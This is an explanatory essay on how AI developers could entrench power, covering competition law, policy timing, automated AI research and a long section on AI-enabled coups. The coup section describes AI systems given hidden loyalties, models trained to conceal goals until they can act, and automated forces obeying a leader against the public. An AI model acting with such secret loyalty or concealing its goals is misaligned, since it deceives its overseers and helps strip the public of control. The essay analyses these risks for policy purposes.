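# How quickly AI developers could entrench their power, and how much time policy has to act

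## What it means for a developer's power to become entrenched

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Businesses, public agencies and individuals rely on those systems more each year, and very few organizations could build an equivalent. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. Its position gives it developer leverage, which is the ability to get its way with rivals, customers or governments because they need its AI or cannot match it. A developer uses leverage when it raises a price and its customers pay, or when it warns that a proposed rule would make a country lose access to the best models and the legislature drops the rule.

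Most commercial power fades, but a developer's power is entrenched once competition, elections, legislation and courts can no longer remove it. The dispute over whether frontier developers could reach that point before governments act is as much about how quickly they could gain power as about how much.

In December 2026 the frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. Meta and several Chinese companies are some distance behind. The Chinese companies mostly publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The leaders have stronger models than the ones they release. Using a model inside the company, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), for example, marks when staff gained access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview separately from when it was released.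 AI also writes most of the leading companies' code. At Anthropic the share was above 80 percent by May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

Experts rank concentrated power among the more serious risks of AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, in which the experts could read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Power centralization was one of five risks to which the panel gave more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. That figure is an average of personal judgments, and it counts a financial loss of over $100 billion as a catastrophe, as well as authoritarian lock-in. It therefore measures worry about concentrated power more than the odds of entrenchment.

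### Why concentration is not enough

In 2007 Nokia sold about four in every ten mobile phones in the world. Apple introduced the iPhone that year, phones running Google's Android software followed, and by 2014 Nokia had sold its handset business to Microsoft. No regulator had to step in. Nokia had plenty of leverage over suppliers and network operators, but its customers replaced their phones every few years and were free to buy another make. Its lead depended on how easily customers could leave and whether a rival could build something better, neither of which could be seen from its market share in 2007.

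Competition law has had to turn the distinction into a test. Under Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can place special duties on a technology company only if, among other conditions, the company has "substantial and entrenched" market power. According to the official notes, the *Commentary on provisions of Act*, this means power that is neither small nor transient. The authority must look at least five years ahead, though it need not prove that the power will last that long. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) instead uses past figures, and presumes an "entrenched and durable position" if a platform has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union in each of the last three financial years. The European Commission can also designate a company that falls short of these numbers,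 after weighing factors such as how hard it is to switch to another supplier.

Both tests assume that the market changes slowly enough to show whether a developer's power lasts, which is hard to assume about AI. As Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), AI models that could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier now do most of the programming at the big AI companies. A five-year forecast from the start of that period would probably have missed this change, and three years of a developer's user numbers would cover products it has since replaced.

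Entrenchment depends on leverage over governments as well as market power. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) describe entrenchment as the ways in which incumbents shield themselves and their policies from normal democratic change. They argue that courts and scholars have focused almost entirely on formal devices, such as election rules and constitutional amendment procedures, and have neglected functional ones, which work through the substance of policy. Functional devices deserve more attention here because a developer cannot rewrite election law. For example, a government would find it awkward to punish a company whose systems run its tax office, even when the law allows it.

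### Degrees of reversibility

We can distinguish three degrees of leverage by how hard each is to undo. Ordinary competition or ordinary law can undo the mildest, as when customers move to a rival or a legislature passes a statute and the company complies. Nokia's dominance was of this kind, so it was never entrenched. The second degree can be undone only by extraordinary means, such as a forced breakup or nationalization. A court may still give the order, but the state has to dismantle the company rather than correct its conduct, and has to endure years of litigation and disruption. At the third degree, no practical means remains. The laws may still exist, but nobody in a position to enforce them is able or willing to do so.

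History has good examples of extraordinary measures reversing entrenched power, but no clear example of a company whose power became irreversible. Amodei names the East India Company and the firms of America's Gilded Age as companies that captured the state or took on some of its functions. Parliament transferred the East India Company's rule in India to the Crown in 1858, after about a century of company rule and a major rebellion, and the US Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. Starr (2019), in *Entrenchment*, similarly argues that arrangements at the foundations of a society, such as aristocratic power and slavery, become hard to reverse but that opponents sometimes overturn them. No company today is close to irreversible power through size alone. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, puts each company's income below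 1 percent of global output.

The case for taking irreversible entrenchment seriously therefore rests on what future AI might do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how, during a period of very rapid AI progress, people could use systems of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. More powerful systems developed later might in principle help restore the balance, but the people who had seized control would own them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a demanding standard for permanence. Such a loss is permanent only if humanity has lost both meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way of getting it back. Handing tasks to AI does not meet that standard as long as people keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the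 arrangement. The same questions apply to one developer's power, including whether a government could still replace that developer as a supplier and whether anyone would carry out the order.

Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorts the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development into reversible, difficult to reverse and almost impossible to reverse in *The Closing Window*. He rates the influence of AI companies as reversible and society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. These ratings are his judgments, without measurements behind them. He also argues, more usefully, that each problem makes the effects of the other worse. A legislature could cut back the companies' influence today, but in a few years that influence may rest on a dependence the legislature cannot undo.

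The changes Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse all concern advances in technique or the creation and release of models. Such changes can weaken a developer, because a rival who holds a copy of a model no longer needs the company that trained it. Governments could therefore lose control of AI without any single company's power becoming entrenched.

### The race between two clocks

Policy lag (L) is the time from the first recognition of a problem to the enforcement of a measure against it. E is the time from the same starting point until developers can block, evade or outlast the measure. The measure can work only if L is less than E, and E minus L is the further delay the process can absorb. In a hypothetical case where enforcement takes 36 months and developers could defeat the measure after 48, there is one year to spare. The policy window is the period in which a government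 can still adopt the measure and enforce it against the developers it binds.

A developer can block a rule before it exists by lobbying, spending money on campaigns or persuading the public. Barnett cites a documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting its critics. Once a rule exists, a developer can evade it. For example, a rule that applies when a company releases a model does not cover a model that the company keeps for its own use. Outlasting only requires waiting, and procedure can favor a company that waits. Under the British Act, the authority has nine months to investigate a company, and if it misses the deadline in a first investigation, the law treats it as having decided not to designate the company.

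Both L and E depend on the measure. A developer might gain the strength to defeat a breakup years before it could defeat a duty to report its test results, and the reporting duty would probably also take less time to enact. Some measures also change E. For example, a rule that makes it cheaper for customers to switch suppliers slows the growth of a developer's leverage, which leaves more time for later measures. A measure that arrives in time can still achieve nothing if it is badly designed.

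Legal scholars call the law's slowness the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Sienicki and Sienicki express a related idea as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time t and C_control(t) is society's capacity to understand, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control, but they concede that this does not by itself make control inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they currently need to be. They also concede that neither quantity has an agreed unit. Comparing L with E avoids that problem because both are in months, but it does not make E any easier to estimate.

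That is a serious weakness. Barnett finds no clear points of no return in the developments he examines, and expects that people may recognize a threshold only after crossing it. He concludes that governments should act early. He seems right about the thresholds, but that alone doesn't justify acting early. People who can't recognize a threshold also can't tell how far away it is, and acting early has its own drawbacks.

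### The Collingridge dilemma

The problem of when to control a technology is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, society can control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

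*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee the air pollution or the lead in gasoline. By the time the harms were clear, change was hard. One reason is that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Another reason, according to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is political, because groups with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it as it spreads. Collingridge also identified features that make a technology slow and expensive to correct, including long lead times, large units, high capital requirements and reliance on specialized infrastructure. He had nuclear power and the space shuttle in mind, but the data centers that train frontier models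 have all four of these features.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people discover a mistake quickly and can undo it cheaply. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge thought such forecasts were unavailable. Croy thinks most technologies fall between the two extremes, with partial forecasts available throughout.

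The historical record supports him up to a point. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that industrial democracies controlled many risks well, especially when a new technology did harm in a familiar way. Controls usually came late and then caught up. But the article counts catching up as success only if nothing collapses or changes irreversibly in the meantime, and entrenchment would be an irreversible change.

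The dilemma applies unevenly to developers' power. Competition authorities already understand lobbying, high switching costs and dependence on a single supplier, so lack of knowledge is a poor reason to leave these problems alone. A lead that widens because AI systems do the research has no precedent and is poorly understood. Control may also be harder than it was with the car, because the companies that gain from delay know the most about what their systems can do. Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic first backed disclosure rules, and he now argues that the risks are clear enough for mandatory testing. He has a commercial stake in the rules he proposes, but his change of position still shows a practical gap in Collingridge's account, which gives no way to tell when the early period has ended.

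### Three routes

A developer could become entrenched through a growing capability lead, measured as the time a rival would need to reach the developer's current level. The main reason to think this lead might grow faster and faster is automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train better AI systems. People who control the best systems could also use them to seize political power, from inside a government or from outside it. Or customers, investors and governments could come to depend on a developer so heavily that acting against it would hurt them more than giving in to it.

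80,000 Hours describes versions of all three and expects them to reinforce one another, because wealth buys political influence and control of a government makes it easier to gain wealth. It adds that AI could weaken the public's ability to understand what is happening and to organize against it, which would make each route harder to notice in time to block it.

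## How automated AI research could lengthen a developer's lead

A three-month lead over the nearest rival is usually a modest advantage, because AI models don't usually improve much in three months. Automated AI research could speed up progress enough to make the same lead a much larger advantage. It could also let the leader progress faster than the rival, extending the lead to six or nine months.

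### The feedback loop

The loop starts when a developer trains a model that is good at programming and running experiments, then uses it internally to do part of the work of building its successor. The successor arrives sooner or performs better than one built by human researchers alone, and it does more of the work in the next round. Rivals cannot use the unreleased model, so they have to do their research with their own weaker models or with whatever the leader already sells, and they get less help in each round.

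Human researchers are scarce and take years to train, but a developer can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. That number also depends on software efficiency, A, which is how much AI work a developer gets from a given number of chips. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good model, and the developer can use the extra copies to improve its software further.

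A larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Economists who study innovation capture this tension in a growth law, and Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, base their forecast for the research group Forethought on a model of this kind:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling effort doubles the pace, but λ is lower if researchers duplicate work or have to wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further improvement becomes as the software gets better.

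If a company employs the same number of people every year, R stays constant and progress slows down, because A^(−β) shrinks as A rises. AI companies have avoided this so far by hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Once AI systems do all the research, R grows in proportion to A, and substituting A for R gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates only if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1, in which case each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer, even though the AI workforce keeps growing. In the long run, r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

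Small differences in r greatly change the pace of progress. If a hypothetical company has λ = 1 and its first doubling of efficiency takes six months, then at r = 2 the second doubling takes about four months, and five doublings take 17 months in all. At r = 1 every doubling takes six months, so five take 30 months. At r = 0.8 they take about 44 months. For values of r above 1, the formula gives infinite efficiency at a finite date, which is impossible, so any forecast also needs a guess about how efficient software can ultimately get.

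### How much progress could fit into a year

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, looked at evidence on how much research effort has improved AI algorithms. They conclude that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, meaning that r in the formula could be above 1. If so, a software intelligence explosion might follow, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms and data very rapidly without more chips. But the evidence comes from human researchers working on earlier algorithms, and r might be lower for the improvements that remain when AI systems take over the research.

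Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. A "year of progress" here means the industry's recent annual progress from better software and more computing power combined, which the explosion would have to match through software alone. Any new chips would add to the total. Both estimates assume that AI systems have already completely automated AI research, and even then there is about a 40 percent chance of three years of progress or less.

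Davidson and Houlden cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a million-fold gain might mean. A developer that began with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top human experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, could end with 30 million much more capable systems, each thinking at 120 times human speed.

They also describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The ceiling on software is especially speculative, because they estimated it by asking various people to guess how far efficiency could rise above the human brain's. In a discussion of the paper, one author accepted as fair the criticism that the ceiling is far more uncertain than their range implies, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The 60 percent figure is best read as two informed people's judgment that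 such an explosion is more likely than not, given full automation.

### What a lead in months is worth

The same lead in months is a larger advantage when progress is faster. If software efficiency doubles every d months, a lead of m months gives the leader 2^(m/d) times the rival's efficiency.

| Doubling time (d) | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
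| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

A developer whose software is eight times more efficient than a rival's is not necessarily eight times as powerful, because the rival could run roughly as many AI systems if it had eight times as many chips. Few rivals have that many spare chips, though, and if software efficiency doubled every month, they would need another eightfold increase if the leader extended its lead by three months.

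A measure kept by METR, an organization that tests AI models, gives a rough idea of how much a lead is worth today. It tracks the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that models complete with a 50% success rate. According to Anthropic, this length used to double every seven months and has recently doubled about every four. A developer with a three-month lead used to have models that could complete tasks 1.3 times as long as its rival's could, and now the same lead means tasks 1.7 times as long. Task length is not the same as software efficiency, but a lead has clearly become more valuable even without an explosion in AI progress.

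The formula assumes that the rival follows the leader's path with a fixed delay, but automated research could lengthen that delay. For example, if the leader's internal models double its pace for six months while a rival three months behind continues at the old speed, the leader makes twelve months of progress at the old speed and the rival makes six, so the lead grows from three months to nine.

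In one recent case, though, the developer that accelerated first lost its advantage after about a year because a rival accelerated too. The blogger nostalgebraist examined each company's best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering, and the company pulled ahead of the others. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025, and it then caught up and took the lead. Rivals can also catch up sooner by building on open-weight models.

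An acceleration that relied on software alone would probably favor a single company more than these earlier ones did. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect it to concentrate power in one country or company, while they expect a "full-stack" explosion, in which AI also speeds up chip manufacturing, to spread power across many countries and industries. The difference seems plausible because a developer can rewrite its software on its own but needs suppliers, factories and power stations in many places to make more chips.

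### OpenAI's training record

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and computer code. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Pretraining loss measures how poorly the model predicts unseen text after the first stage, so lower is better. Companies usually keep it secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published his company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, and argued that the industry needed a shared measure on which to base safety standards.

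*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (2022), all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes one unreleased OpenAI model.

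In a post quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as loss falls from about 0.70 to 0.68, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI would take about 11 months to cross that range at the older rate and less than seven weeks at the newer one, which could leave a government much less time to respond.

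Automated research may explain why the rate changed, but the dates also fit a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI applied a backlog of human ideas and then used computing power it had previously been unable to use well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Pretraining began to improve again only with GPT-5.3. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

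If a backlog explains the faster fall in loss, the fall should soon slow again as the backlog runs out, whereas automated research should keep the new rate going or increase it. There is less than a year of data since the break, which is too little to tell which explanation is right. Mowshowitz also reports a suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though he doubts it. OpenAI admits that the test sample is small, and its models have changed how they split text into pieces, which affects the score.

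Loss is also only a partial measure of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's falling loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and stressed that loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. Comparing the two companies' curves also doesn't show how far ahead either one is. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models split text into many more pieces per word, which lowers their loss whether or not they are better.

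Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses broader measures and finds that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, well before the break in OpenAI's loss. A fourth metric in the same analysis, based on a test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. These results suggest that new training methods drove much of the earlier speed-up, perhaps mainly on the kinds of task that developers trained for. They don't rule out a growing contribution from AI research assistants since then.

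### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provides more direct evidence about automated research. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code means AI coding tools alone make an individual Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive.

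Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the real figure was somewhat lower, and developers often overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February that relied on an earlier staff survey. It objected to the small sample and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and concluded that the survey was weak evidence about risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

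Tests with a fixed task avoid these problems. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the result. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these figures don't measure speed-ups of real training runs, because they depend on how much the starting code can be improved.

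Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. But in 127 other moments, when the human's move was already strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

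Models have also run a whole research project. Anthropic had a group of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, study whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

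All these figures come from a company describing its own work. METR later got unusual access to check how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. Even with that evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain how to interpret it. Outsiders who want to know how fast Anthropic's lead is growing therefore have to do without the best data, which Anthropic withheld to protect that lead.

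### Bottlenecks

When a company automates most of its research, the work left to humans limits how much faster the whole can go. If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times as fast and humans do the remaining 20 percent at the old speed, the research takes 28 percent of the original time, making it about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it: as Claude wrote more code, human review of the code became a bottleneck, and the company has since added automated reviewers. The limit disappears as the human share of the work approaches zero, so the overall speedup depends heavily on whether models learn to choose research directions well.

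A serious objection to the feedback loop is that experiments need chips as well as researchers. If a company's chips are already busy with experiments, a million extra AI researchers would only lengthen the queue. R would stop growing with A, and progress would slow down as it does with a constant human staff. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. This is a good answer for findings that researchers can establish on small models, but it is weaker for findings they have to confirm at full size, because developers keep making the largest models larger. In Anthropic's supervision project, for example, the agents' success on a small scale did not carry over cleanly.

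Training is slow as well. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, according to gw, so a company could complete at most four in a row each year. Fitting ten years of progress into one year would require each run to bring two and a half years' worth. Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient algorithms shorten training runs, just as they make experiments cheaper. But a developer can't use the same gain both to shorten a run and to train a stronger model. It can also improve a model without repeating pretraining, as OpenAI did when it got from GPT-4o to o3 largely through reinforcement learning. Slow training therefore seems to make the most extreme forecasts less likely without ruling out acceleration.

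The formula already includes diminishing returns as β, so the dispute about them is about the size of r, and we can't infer from past data what r will be after AI takes over research. Anthropic concedes that its rising curves may turn out to be S-curves, which flatten after a steep middle part, or that shortages of chips and electricity may slow progress. It considers a stall unlikely because none of its measures has flattened yet, but an S-curve also shows no flattening until shortly before it levels off.

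### From under a year to no date at all

At the fast end of the range, a developer makes more than three years of progress in less than a year after full automation. A three-month lead would then amount to at least nine months of progress at today's pace, or two and a half years if the developer made ten years of progress in one. This assumes that AI systems do all the research, that r stays above 1 long enough, that the compute needed for experiments falls as quickly as software improves, and that no rival has comparable systems. The year begins only when automation is essentially complete. A deliberately simple model that Kwa published in February 2026, listed in METR's *Notes*, puts 99 percent automation at around 2032. Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, but that could happen long before AI does all the research.

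In the slow scenarios, humans still choose the research directions, chips limit the experiments, or r is below 1. Models keep improving, but a three-month lead remains worth about as much as it is now, and we can't use automated research to predict a date by which any developer would become entrenched.

A developer could also gain a long lead without an intelligence explosion. If AI doubled the leader's overall pace while a rival continued at the old speed, a three-month lead would grow to 15 months within a year. This would require the rival to lack comparable research models for the whole year, but at present OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have their own.

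## How a lead could be turned into political control

A company with far better AI than anyone else still has to pay taxes and obey the courts, because the state can send the police if it refuses. The company's leaders can turn its lead into political control only if they can stop the police, the army and the civil service from acting against them, or can make these institutions act for them.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state illegally. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are the most likely to do this. Their argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. They write that such AI was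 far beyond anything that existed in April 2025, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, which limits what the dictator can do. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coup attempts are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

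That expectation can matter more than the number of troops on each side. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 podcast interview, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book about military coups. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side, so plotters succeed by convincing them that the coup has already won. The plotters capture a radio station and announce victory, and if nobody contradicts them, the announcement starts to look true. A coup can succeed this way with only a few battalions. But the new rulers still need the rest of society to cooperate, and Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power after discontent spread.

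AI workers could remove the need for human cooperation both during a coup and afterwards. A robot soldier would fire on a crowd or arrest a judge if instructed to. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and a ruler could eventually replace even the human supporters who helped in the coup. If Singh is right, plotters would need to control only enough automated forces to make resistance look hopeless, not a fully automated army.

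Private companies have had little success at taking political control. Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that has staged a coup, and the nearest precedent he offers is the American fruit company that arranged one in a poor country. He points to two obstacles. A manufacturer needs soldiers to use its weapons, and they answer to the state. A country also buys from several manufacturers, which would all have to join the plot. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and a developer with a long enough lead might remove the second by becoming the only supplier of the AI that designs and runs them.

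### Loyalty and access

Forethought identifies three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities that could decide a struggle for power.

The danger of open loyalty comes mostly from heads of state. A US president commands the armed forces and could argue that military robots should obey presidential orders. Davidson thinks this would violate the purpose of the Constitution but might be legal, because its framers did not foresee robot armies. A chief executive has no such claim on an army but does have authority inside the company. For example, managers could insist that the AI systems replacing their engineers follow any legal instruction, arguing that further ethical limits would slow the work. But Forethought points out that some steps toward a coup, such as giving an AI system a hidden loyalty, might not be illegal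 in themselves.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would secretly work for someone else while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. This risk comes mainly from companies, because they build the systems, while a president can often demand loyalty openly. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their goals until they have a chance to act on them. In 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard to add to a prominent model unnoticed. Automated research could make this easier, because fewer people would see how the company builds its models. If the company were also far ahead, outside auditors might lack the skill or tools to find a hidden loyalty.

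Internal deployment also gives company leaders exclusive access by default. A head of state would have to intervene in AI development to get the same advantage, perhaps by merging the leading companies into one government project. Access could also narrow within a company. Executives might have good reason to restrict a model that excels at hacking, so that terrorists can't use it. But if they barred the public and most employees while exempting themselves, a handful of people would have a capability nobody else could match.

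### From internal deployment to control of institutions

In a July 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson said he could not rule out that AI would automate AI research within three years, that a few people would control superintelligent AI a year later, and that someone would use it to take power the year after that. On that timetable, an attempt would come in about mid-2030. If AI research is not almost fully automated until around 2032, as Kwa's simple model suggests, the same intervals put the attempt in about 2034.

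The company's path to political control begins with internal deployment, months before public release. Many people could still interfere at this stage. Employees work with the new models every day, directors can dismiss the chief executive, and legislators can require the company to disclose what it has built. According to Forethought, companies had no obligation in April 2025 to tell the public what their internal models could do.

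Next, AI systems replace the company's researchers, which happens by mid-2028 in Davidson's fast case. During the changeover, employees can warn outsiders or refuse to help, but each departure leaves fewer people who understand what the company is doing. The board keeps its legal powers throughout, but may find them hard to use if everything it knows about the company's models comes from the chief executive.

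The chief executive then has the AI workforce make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and that generation does the same to its successors. Forethought does not say how long this would take. A few months to a year seems a reasonable guess, since at least one new generation of models would have to be trained at today's speeds. The remaining staff could still discover the secret loyalty, as could auditors with full access to the models and their training records. Rival companies could help look for it if their own AI was good enough.

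Governments and armed forces would then have to adopt systems that carry the hidden loyalty. This is probably the hardest step to do quickly. Davidson's fast case leaves about a year for it, which is very little time to equip an army, although a confrontation with a rival power could persuade a government to hurry. He doubts that a company's general-purpose model would control weapons directly. Contractors would probably build hundreds of specialized systems, and the loyalty would have to be built into enough of them while military reviewers looked for flaws and foreign spies. He thinks this may be impossible. Procurement officials, contractors, legislators and courts could each block the step, and a ministry could make it much harder by buying from several independent developers.

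In the last step, the systems act on the executive's orders. Coups usually succeed or fail within days, so by then only armed forces, domestic or foreign, that do not depend on the company's AI could respond in time.

Forethought also imagines a company that never needs to sell to the army. It automates its own research and then most other work, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. The government eventually takes the extraordinary step of trying to break it up, but it has waited too long, and the chief executive turns the robots to making weapons. However, factories on that scale are hard to miss, so this route should give more warning than a hidden loyalty would.

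80,000 Hours describes a slower scenario in which nobody stages a coup. A fictional American company, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029, and the US government responds to Chinese competition by placing all American AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its computer systems. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, the council's economic models predict a collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035, the two companies' executives could take over openly but have no need to. This fictional scenario is not evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but it shows how a policy window could close with every law still in force, because the president is afraid to use the legal power to stop the merger.

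### Davidson's odds

In the July 2025 interview, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent over the next 30 years. He thought existing political trends alone would make it around 2 percent. His reasons were that AI was improving quickly, the United States had shown no interest in regulating AI companies, and other institutions were doing a poor job of limiting the president's power. His estimate covers coups by both presidents and companies, and he did not divide it between them.

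The episode's original page, the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, lists risk estimates for both 5 and 30 years, but Davidson gave no number when the interviewer asked about five years. He said there was some risk, but only because automated research might set off an intelligence explosion. Without that possibility he would see none, because AI was much better at coding than at controlling robots. Spreading his 10 percent evenly over 30 years, which gives less than 2 percent for any five, would misrepresent his view because he expects the danger to depend on when AI research accelerates.

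A month later, on AXRP, he again said 10 percent for the United States, this time without a time limit, and called the number "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI, that little would restrain their chief executives, and that those executives would want somewhat more power than they had. He was less sure that an executive would do something as extreme as ordering a hidden loyalty, or that it would work. He gave each of those two steps a 40 percent chance, which makes 16 percent together, and rounded down to about 10. He then wondered whether the number should be higher, because a president could also stage a coup without a company's help.

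The two steps matter more than the total because readers can replace Davidson's guesses with their own. Someone who puts the chance that an executive would attempt a coup at only 10 percent, but agrees with Davidson about the rest, gets 4 percent for the company route. Neither of his 40 percent figures is based on data, and there may be no useful data to collect, since no executive has ever had the opportunity he describes.

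### What the state can still do

One objection is that a company has no army to defend it against the government. Its data centers are large buildings at known addresses that need constant electricity and cooling. Police can occupy them, and a utility can disconnect them. A company with its own power plant still needs fuel. It could copy its models elsewhere, but very few places have enough chips to run them in the numbers a coup would require. The state can also arrest the company's chief executive.

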